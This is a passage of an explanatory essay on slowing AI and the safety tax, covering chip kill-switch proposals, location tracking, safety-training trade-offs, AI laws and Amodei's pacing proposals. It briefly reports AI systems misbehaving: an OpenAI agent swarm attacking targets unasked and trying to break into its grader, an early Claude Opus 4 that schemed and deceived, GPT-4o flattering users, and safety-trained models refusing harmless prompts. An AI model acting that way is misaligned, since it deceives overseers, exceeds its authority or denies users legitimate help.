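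Congress might also reduce liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Ohm expects much of the liability to come from state law, so the draft's effect depends heavily on how much state law it would override. The White House has persuaded AI executives to sign safety commitments that President Trump calls "morally binding".

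### How the soft pause would work

Buterin's fallback is a soft pause. Every new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it keep running only if it received three digital signatures each week, from three different international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one data centre running without keeping them all running. If any body refused to sign, all the chips would stop within a week.

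This is his answer to the military exemption. A government that orders companies to shut down can exempt its army, but it can't exempt anyone from a lock that opens for everyone or no one. He would exclude laptops, partly to keep kill switches out of people's homes. He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. That may be optimistic, since the first Covid vaccines took under a year instead of the usual ten or so, which suggests a factor closer to ten.

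How many years of growth such a cut would undo depends on how fast computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) reports that capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If total capacity grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold cut undoes n years of growth, where gⁿ = 10.

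| Yearly growth in capacity | Growth undone by a 90% cut | Growth undone by a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 4.6-fold | 1.5 years | 3 years |

A company left with a tenth of its chips could run only a tenth as many AI agents. A training run that normally takes three months would take two and a half years, longer than the pause.

These figures leave out improvements in algorithms. If researchers reduced the computing power needed for the same work to a third each year, they would make up for a tenfold cut in about two years. They would probably progress more slowly than that, because they also need chips for their experiments. But existing models would remain, and so would the knowledge of how to build them.

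The cut also delays AI by fewer years than the table shows, because the chips are switched back on after the pause. If factories kept producing chips during a two-year pause and total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, there would be more than six times as much at the end as at the start, all available at once. Bostrom lists this sudden leap among the ways a pause could backfire. The three bodies could avoid it by switching chips back on in batches, but then different chips would need different signatures, and governments could start arguing for their own chips to come first.

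### Chips without locks

The chips that companies have already bought don't have these locks. If every new chip had one and capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, unlocked chips would still make up 40% of total capacity after one year, 10% after two and a half years, and 1% after five. Their share would fall a little faster as old chips wore out. Pressing the button would therefore return the world to roughly the capacity it had when the rule began. If every new chip had carried a lock since Buterin's essay, the bodies could now switch off just over 80% of the world's AI capacity. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can't wait five years for a 99% cut, so they would also need a way to disable or collect older chips.

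Secret data centres become more dangerous as the cut in computing capacity gets deeper. Suppose a government hides unlocked chips equal to 2% of the world's capacity. It would own a sixth of the capacity still running after a 90% cut, and two thirds after a 99% cut. A shallow pause might therefore be safer than a deep one unless inspectors could check the factories. Inspection is more practical because very few factories can make the most advanced chips, but Taiwan and China would both have to let the inspectors in.

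The three bodies would also have to be extremely reliable. Together they would issue 156 signatures a year, and one missing signature would stop the world's AI. If each signature had a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be about 14% a year. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would also slow an emergency stop. Deliberate refusals are harder to deal with, because any country that controlled one body could threaten to shut down every AI-dependent hospital and bank unless it got what it wanted.

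A global off switch seems to conflict with a philosophy of decentralization. Buterin replies that if people must accept limits, everyone should accept them equally. He contrasts this with Aschenbrenner's proposal that America should race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits. As long as nobody had unlocked chips, nobody could use Buterin's switch to build a superintelligence or to keep only their own machines running. The switch therefore gives the bodies that control it less power than a licensing office would have, since that office could choose who may build AI. But it still creates a small group that could do enormous damage, and d/acc is supposed to make people less dependent on such groups.

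Buterin expects laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years. That is plausible for running models, and it may even happen sooner. A good laptop can already run models that beat the original GPT-4 on most tests, and GPT-4 needed a data centre in 2023. The forecast is much less plausible for training. A 100-watt laptop uses a millionth of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre, so it could catch up in five years only if chips and algorithms together became about 16 times more efficient every year. The soft pause might therefore delay the first superintelligence for longer than Buterin suggests, but it wouldn't do much to stop people from running a dangerous model whose weights had already leaked.

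### Location checks and verified pauses

Inspectors need to know where AI chips are before they can check on them. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a question and times its signed answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, which rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

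*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compares several ways to track chips. It favours timed signals, or "pings", backed up by physical inspections, and judges the cost feasible but not trivial. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings and would mostly give investigators leads to follow. A slow answer, for example, might mean the chip is far away or only that the network is busy. Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is doing.

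The chip industry has sent mixed messages about whether chips can be tracked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an account from Bill Foster, a congressman who supports tracking. The industry's trade group had called the proposed rules "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

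Those rules are in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which Congress was still negotiating in November 2026 as part of its annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to require tracking. On-site inspections, described as "periodic", are only one of several options. Rehman, who has no legal background, wants them to be random so that nobody can move chips before the inspectors arrive. This is a good point, and the wording would be easy to change.

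Nothing in this bill would create a soft pause. Nvidia campaigns against "kill switches", and the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill by claiming that it forbids them. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, which is weaker than a ban. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down or stop their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That would be useful in an emergency at one American company, but a single government would control the switch and could exempt its own military. The switch also couldn't stop copies of a model that people have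 already downloaded.

Smuggling shows how hard enforcement can be. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A lock would address this better than a location check, because smuggled chips would stop along with all the others unless someone broke the lock.

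The most detailed proposal for a verified slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by the group behind *AI 2027*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes it as a deal in which America and China slow AI down and share their research. They would jointly control the supply of chips, tell each other where existing ones are, and open every data centre to auditors. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's computing power. In the scenario, superintelligence takes off in 2040 instead of 2030, when the group otherwise expects it, and some of the wealth from AI goes to defensive technology. A ten-year slowdown would give people far more time to install air filters than Buterin's pause of one or two years.

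Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan, but he wants people to take it seriously. Many critics say that America or China would never agree to it. Others call control over computing power authoritarian. He replies that accepting real sacrifices to deal with a huge danger isn't the same as tyranny. Inspecting data centres is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone's laptop use. But two governments that jointly controlled the world's supply of AI chips would hold the kind of power that Buterin wanted to divide among three bodies.

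Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks verification and transparency would achieve a lot even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. America's location checks could be a start, but the Chip Security Act covers only chips abroad, and China has little reason to let anyone track its computing power unless America does the same at home.

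## Does making AI safer slow it down?

A soft pause would slow AI down on purpose. Most safety measures have other aims, such as stopping a model from helping terrorists, but they may slow progress as a side effect. Researchers use the term "safety tax", or "alignment tax", for the capability, time or money given up to make an AI system safer. If the tax is close to zero, even accelerationists have little reason to object to safety work, but if it is high, companies that are careful about safety will fall behind those that aren't.

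### What safety training does to a model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported an encouraging early result in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the answers it gave. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the final training runs took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

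But InstructGPT's scores fell on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training material back in recovered most of the loss. The result is also weak evidence of how much teaching a model to refuse would hurt its performance, because "alignment" here mostly meant following instructions. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

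In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They trained an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. One set of examples, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. The other, DirectRefusal, contained a short stock thought followed by a refusal. They then tested the model on maths and science, and on 1,000 harmful questions it hadn't seen. Training on DirectRefusal reduced the model's reasoning ability more than training on SafeChain did.

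| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 41% | 17% |
| After reasoning training | 63% | 60% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56% | 31% |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32% | 1% |

Learning to reason made the model far more willing to answer harmful questions, and safety training with DirectRefusal then left it worse at reasoning than before it had learned. Safety training can also reduce a model's ability without making it safer. After another model, LIMO32B, was trained on SafeChain, its score on a science test fell by eight points and its harmful answers rose slightly.

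Still, this was a crude fix. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes, and one of the "harmful" questions the paper shows asks for a Spanish swear word. A company with months to work on the problem should be able to do better, and later researchers have already done so.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the loss in reasoning ability came from making a model imitate another system's writing. They had a smaller model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Ordinary training on the DirectRefusal examples cut its average reasoning score from 58% to 19%, while training on the rewritten examples left it at 49%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Its safety score was 96% with the rewritten examples and 99.5% with the originals. On another set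 of examples, rewriting recovered only a fifth of the lost reasoning.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to stop safety training from undoing reasoning in the first place. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each step can be treated as an arrow. Let s be the arrow that most improves safety and r the one that most improves reasoning. If they point partly in opposite directions, so that s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

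s − (s·r / |r|²) r

which removes the part of s that works against r. For example, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−3, 4), the corrected step is (0, 4). It no longer pushes reasoning backwards, but its length is 4 instead of 5, so the model also learns a little less about safety.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, the method raised the average safety score from 44% to 93%, while general ability slipped from 65.5% to 64.8%. In DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times larger, a measure of safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%, and a test of general knowledge fell by just over one point. Sun and colleagues conclude that they have effectively eliminated the safety tax. But the smaller model also refused 48% of harmless prompts, up from under 5%, so some of the tax seems to remain in the form of refusals rather than lower test scores. A second version, with extra training on harmless prompts, refused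 22% of them but was slightly less safe. The researchers used harmless prompts that look dangerous, so ordinary users would get far fewer refusals, though a nurse asking about overdoses might get quite a lot.

Some of the loss is harder to notice because the model still answers. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four models with copies whose refusal mechanism they had disabled, using harmless questions on sensitive subjects in six languages. Even when both versions answered, an AI judge often preferred the copy's answer, usually because it was more practical or more complete. Most of the non-English languages lost more usefulness than English did, and many of them also got less protection from harmful answers. Greater safety can't explain the larger loss in those languages, since their users were less protected. It looks more like poor calibration, which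 better training could fix.

It may be possible to improve safety and ability together. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught small models about safety before the final stages of training, which is earlier than usual, and used the same reasoning format for safety questions and ordinary tasks. In the largest of three Qwen models, successful attacks fell from 25% to 5% and the general score rose from 70% to 77%. However, the extra training also included many ordinary tasks, so the comparison with the original model doesn't show that learning about safety raised the general score.

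One review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), finds that the fixes leave a slight loss, while another, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), warns against assuming that a loss is unavoidable. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) offers some evidence of a small underlying conflict. In two models, the internal directions associated with better reasoning and with refusal pointed slightly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.13 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). Most of a model's gain in reasoning therefore does not affect the refusal direction. A loss this small should be acceptable, at least for the kind of safety these tests measure.

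### Safety scores that rise on their own

Some of what is called "safety" improves simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests into a single measure of capability. They checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

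| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers people like in conversation | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

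Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

An accelerationist could take the top of the table as good news. If better models make fewer mistakes, faster progress really does make them safer in that respect. But it would have happened anyway, so it doesn't show that safety research is keeping up. The bottom of the table matters more for catastrophes, and there capability makes things worse. (The result for biological weapons is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more biology will know more dangerous biology.)

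The chat models in that study are old now, but the problem remains. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack. It also finds that 24 of 40 agent benchmarks measure only safety, so a model could score well on them by being useless, and the results wouldn't show it.

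In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a benchmark with nearly this flaw. Models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527), higher than five of the 21 models tested.

The same researchers also found an apparent trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. Among seven models, those that refused harmful tasks more often seemed worse at recognizing harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was almost exactly zero. A handful of models is therefore too few to show that safety must make models worse, or that it never does.

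### The cost of careful releases

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, a much more capable model. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Automated tests have improved since 2023, but they are best at finding problems people have already thought of.

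Testing a model for a month before release delays users by a month. It delays the company's next model by much less, because most researchers can keep working, often with the help of the unreleased one. Testing before release therefore slows AI development less than it appears to. But when researchers are already using the model, this testing does nothing to prevent an accident inside the company.

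Safety work also takes computing power from other research. If a company's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, giving 10% of it to safety sets the amount left for other work back by about six weeks, and giving 30% sets it back by a little under five months. This delay doesn't grow each year unless the slower company also loses customers and can't afford to expand as fast.

Staged access holds back more useful work. While Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, nobody else could use a model that could also have helped with ordinary research. By Andreessen's reasoning about delay, some of that lost research might have saved lives.

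Outside testing can save a developer more money than it costs by finding problems before customers do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, says that the testing group Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived people so readily. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it.

Safeguards that refuse dangerous requests have quickly become less of a burden. Anthropic protects some models with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for help with weapons. In January 2025, it reported that an early version cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test, but used about 24% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, it reported a version that needed only about 1% more computing power and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. These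 are the company's own figures, but if they are accurate, the safeguard now adds little burden.

Careless releases cause setbacks too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the updated model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company started withdrawing the update three days later. More time for testing might not have helped, because OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in trials liked it.

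AI companies faced more serious consequences for safety failures in 2026. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. After an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model, according to notes that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*. Mowshowitz also says that the American government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 temporarily. A month of extra testing sets a company back less than losing a model or a country's customers. But a company may still skip the testing if it expects to avoid those consequences, especially if other people would suffer most of the damage.

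### What the laws require

American laws on frontier models mostly require companies to document things, although accelerationists often say that AI regulation seriously slows progress. California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act would create similar rules nationwide.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Status |
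|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with a similar revenue threshold | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
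| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Manage risks, publish model reports, undergo independent audits, report incidents | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Test for and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Companies that make or use AI for things like hiring and credit | Manage risks, keep records, check data, ensure human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

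SB 53 fines companies up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. It doesn't make companies wait for a licence or require them to reduce risk to a set level. So it can hardly slow AI down, but it also can't stop a company from releasing something dangerous, as long as the company honestly describes what it is doing.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors drew the bill from the broader Great American AI Act. Mowshowitz, who hadn't yet read the full text, notes that the bill includes an emergency power to shut models down and a licensing scheme for only the very largest developers. But he points out that it doesn't require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level, and that it would permanently override state laws.

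The bill's sponsors present it as good for innovation. They told Ripon Advance, in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that it would avoid a patchwork of state rules and give developers "clear rules of the road". One set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty, but if federal officials didn't enforce those rules, states couldn't step in. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, and a safety group still objected that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

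### What compliance costs, and for whom

Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because the people making them have different aims. In 2025 Will Rinehart, an economist at the pro-market American Enterprise Institute, asked several AI models how long it would take to comply with a draft of the RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $560,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Asking chatbots is a weak method, and audits like those in the FRONTIER Act would cost more. But the cost would have to be about ten times the highest estimate to reach 1% of that company's revenue.

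Peter Goettler, who heads the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that rules based on a model's size or computing power favour large companies over newcomers. Mowshowitz replies in *AI #132 Part 2* that a rule covering only large companies can't favour them over the small ones it exempts. Mowshowitz is right about the direct costs, but Goettler would have a better case about companies just above the threshold, since the same $560,000 is a hundred times larger as a share of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue than for one with $50 billion. Start-ups may also worry that officials will lower the threshold later.

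His argument works much better against Europe's rules on high-risk uses, which do reach small companies. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it, or 5% to 9% of the price in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization takes money from tech companies, used the same underlying study but estimated that a business with €10 million in sales could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, and that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years.

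Researchers who had worked on that study replied that the think tank had applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI in general. Most of the €400,000 is also for setting up a quality control system from scratch, and a company making medical devices would already have one. A small recruitment start-up probably wouldn't, so €400,000 may be about right for some of the companies least able to afford it.

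In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules. It said the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and many countries hadn't appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to make European companies more competitive, and expected its wider package of digital reforms to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The delay became law in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Rules on uses like hiring now take effect in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those on AI inside regulated products in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

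More than a hundred civil-society groups had opposed the reforms as a retreat from people's rights. But the missing standards were a real problem, because a company that doesn't know what the law requires may spend more than it needs to or avoid the market. Some of the problems that accelerationists blame on safety rules arise because the rules are unfinished. The delay did not loosen the Act's duties on frontier models, which matter most for the risk of catastrophe.

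### Would safety rules hand the lead to China?

The most politically effective argument against safety rules is that China won't follow them. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies could build the most powerful AI first, which would make the world less free and perhaps put a less careful developer in the lead. Customers could also switch to Chinese models. A programmer whose American model keeps refusing harmless requests can download a Chinese one whose safeguards anyone can remove.

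How much a delay matters to America's lead over China depends on its length. Lee and Barry estimate that the best Chinese open-weight model is six to seven months behind on hacking. A month of testing or a law that requires a few thousand hours of paperwork from a company won't use up that lead, but a two-year pause that only America observed could easily do so. People who use the same argument against both are treating a negligible delay as if it gave up the lead. Senator Mark Warner, who wants America to win the race, said in an interview Mowshowitz quotes that trying to do so with "no guardrails at all" is "not the right model".

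Chinese companies face rules too. Since 2023 they have had to register chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Much of this is censorship, which does nothing to prevent a catastrophe but still takes time. Some of the work on reducing the burden of safety measures is also Chinese. Sun's team is mostly from Zhejiang University and Xie's is mostly from Sun Yat-sen University, and companies anywhere can use their published methods.

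Some safety measures help a developer keep its lead. If spies steal a model's weights, the developer can quickly lose its advantage, so money spent on guarding them helps both safety and competitiveness. The argument about China is strongest against measures that take many months and that only one side adopts. It also supports an agreement that binds both sides, though many people who make the argument don't expect China to keep one.

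### Customers pay for their own safety

Defenders of safety rules often answer that safety helps a technology spread. As the Comet showed, passengers avoid planes that crash. More recently, Boeing rushed its 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. US regulators grounded the model for 20 months, and the company lost roughly $20 billion.

The same is true of much of AI. A bank won't let an agent handle payments if the agent sometimes sends money to the wrong account, so making it reliable speeds up adoption. InstructGPT is another example, since people preferred the aligned model. A company that neglected this sort of safety would probably grow more slowly.

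However, customers mainly pay for safety that protects themselves. Airline passengers care much less about people under the flight path, so it was largely government noise limits that made airports quieter. Similarly, a bank will pay for an AI agent that doesn't lose its money, but it gains almost nothing if the same model refuses to help a stranger design a virus. Some customers would even pay to have the refusals removed.

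An AI company that causes a disaster would also damage public trust in its careful competitors. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, people turned against nuclear power in general, including plants with good safety records. Those accidents were one reason the public wanted so much regulation, which accelerationists consider excessive and blame, with some justification, for nuclear power's decline.

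### When more safety means less speed

Some safety measures slow development much more than others, which is why people can look at the same company and disagree about whether safety slows it down. In this example with invented numbers, a new model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and its developer can take the following measures in order.

| Measure | Extra delay | Chance of an accident afterwards |
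|---|---|---|
| Fix faults that customers complain about | None | 7% |
| Run automated safety tests | 1 week | 4% |
| Have outside experts try to break it | 4 weeks | 3% |
| Release it only to trusted users at first | 26 weeks | 2.5% |

The first three percentage points of safety add no delay, the next three add a week, one more adds four weeks, and the final half-point adds six months. Someone who has only seen companies skip the automated tests will think safety causes almost no delay, while someone who has waited six months for a model will think the delay is ruinous. A developer that has already taken the quick measures can't become safer without slowing down, unless someone finds a better method.

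Better methods do appear, as Anthropic's classifiers show. If a new tool did the outside experts' work in one week, the developer could reach 3% after two weeks instead of five. It could use the extra three weeks to test for other dangers, or release the model earlier. In a competitive market it will be tempted to release early, in which case the tool would speed up AI without making it safer.

The dangers also grow as models become more capable. Suppose the next model starts with a 20% chance of an accident, and each measure removes the same share of the risk as before. Even if the developer takes every measure and waits 31 weeks, the chance is still 5%, twice what it was for the previous model. The developer would then have to invent better measures, hold the model back, or accept more risk than last time.

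## Should careful companies race ahead?

A company that holds back a risky model doesn't stop its competitors from releasing theirs. This is the main argument for working at the frontier in the name of safety. If someone will build extremely powerful AI anyway, the argument goes, it should be someone careful. Anthropic is the best-known company to act on this argument, and Dario Amodei has defended it in several essays. In the autumn of 2026, the argument divided people who had mostly agreed about how dangerous AI is.

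### What Amodei promises and fears

Amodei is as optimistic about the benefits of AI as many accelerationists. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), he suggested that powerful AI could bring a century of scientific and social progress in five to ten years. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* lists 18 predictions from the essay, including a cut of at least 95% in cancer deaths and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. The site's estimate that the world is 18% of the way there means little, because the scores are its own guesses and Amodei's five to ten years start only once powerful AI exists. But the promised benefits matter to the argument about risk, because in Jones's model a doubled lifespan could justify accepting a nearly 30% chance of extinction.

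Amodei usually writes about AI's dangers rather than its benefits. He explained in 2024 that markets will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can still change how likely a disaster is. He also didn't want to sound like a propagandist for his own company. Andreessen trusts markets to handle both the benefits and the dangers, so on this point Amodei is much closer to Buterin.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, is about those dangers. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times faster than people. He fears that such systems could develop goals nobody intended, help small groups make biological weapons, or help a government establish a worldwide dictatorship. He asks for strict controls on chip exports and legal limits on AI surveillance.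 Otherwise he wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", starting with limited rules and strengthening them if clear evidence of imminent danger appears.

Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI within months. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that measures like transparency laws and export controls were not enough, although they had felt like all that was possible. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down.

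Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

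He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to scheme or hack. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This fits Bostrom's view that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system to study. But a pause in 2023 would have given people three more years for work that doesn't require a capable model to experiment on, such as securing old software and cleaning the air in buildings.

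### How much Amodei's limits would slow AI

The speed limit Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is mainly a waiting period. A company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated how much each version would delay AI if companies applied it to every improvement.

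| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median guesses from a very uncertain model, but the largest is less than half the shorter delay that Amodei says would be so useful. Lifland also estimates that if other research continued, a six-week delay to a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because researchers can improve AI in many other ways. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research.

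### Racing to the top

Amodei says Anthropic can make the whole industry safer by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins the company because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. He denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that the method works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

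Recruits can probably push for the kind of safety that customers don't pay for, since a talented engineer might turn down a job at a company whose models help people make viruses. That pressure will weaken as AI does more of the engineers' work. It also doesn't affect a company that can find enough engineers who don't care about safety. Amodei's requests for legislation suggest that he doesn't think the race to the top is enough either.

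Mowshowitz complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more to Amodei's position as head of Anthropic than to his reasoning. He agrees that competition for money is pushing AI companies to be reckless, so he doesn't want them to regulate themselves. Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Quartz had already described the January essay as partly a "positioning statement" from a billionaire asking society to restrain a technology he is racing to build.

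A slowdown would help preserve Anthropic's lead, so its support for one is weak evidence that the company is putting safety first. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk also responded favourably, which is more informative because they have less to gain from preserving the companies' current positions. Still, they were responding to an essay, and neither they nor Anthropic has yet given up much.

Amodei has written, in a passage quoted by the blogger cyanbane, that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power. It is harder for outsiders to check whether someone has given away power than whether they have given away money. Anthropic has a trust with the right to elect most of its board, and the trust's members may not own Anthropic stock. But OpenAI's board also looked independent in 2023, and it lost its fight with Altman within days.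 Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees may prove a better check, because they could tell the public what they saw.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* discusses what careful people should do if the AI race continues. He coined the term SURA for three demands, which Mowshowitz quotes: companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not their competitors do; employees who take it seriously must quit, even if they work on alignment and their company is better than the others; and countries must restrict AI, even if they expect their rivals to keep racing. Alexander objects that these demands come "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

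In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander also argues that a global pause, Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen, so many of the futures that turn out well are ones in which the fallback, Plan C, works. Plan A needs a worried public, informed politicians and ways to verify that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs companies near the front that care about alignment. If the people who care most all resign, their companies will be worse prepared for Plan C, and Alexander doubts that their leaving would make Plan A more likely.

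He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who believes some combination of these claims: alignment is nearly hopeless, at least during a race; building superintelligence in these conditions is wrong whatever the consequences; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause.

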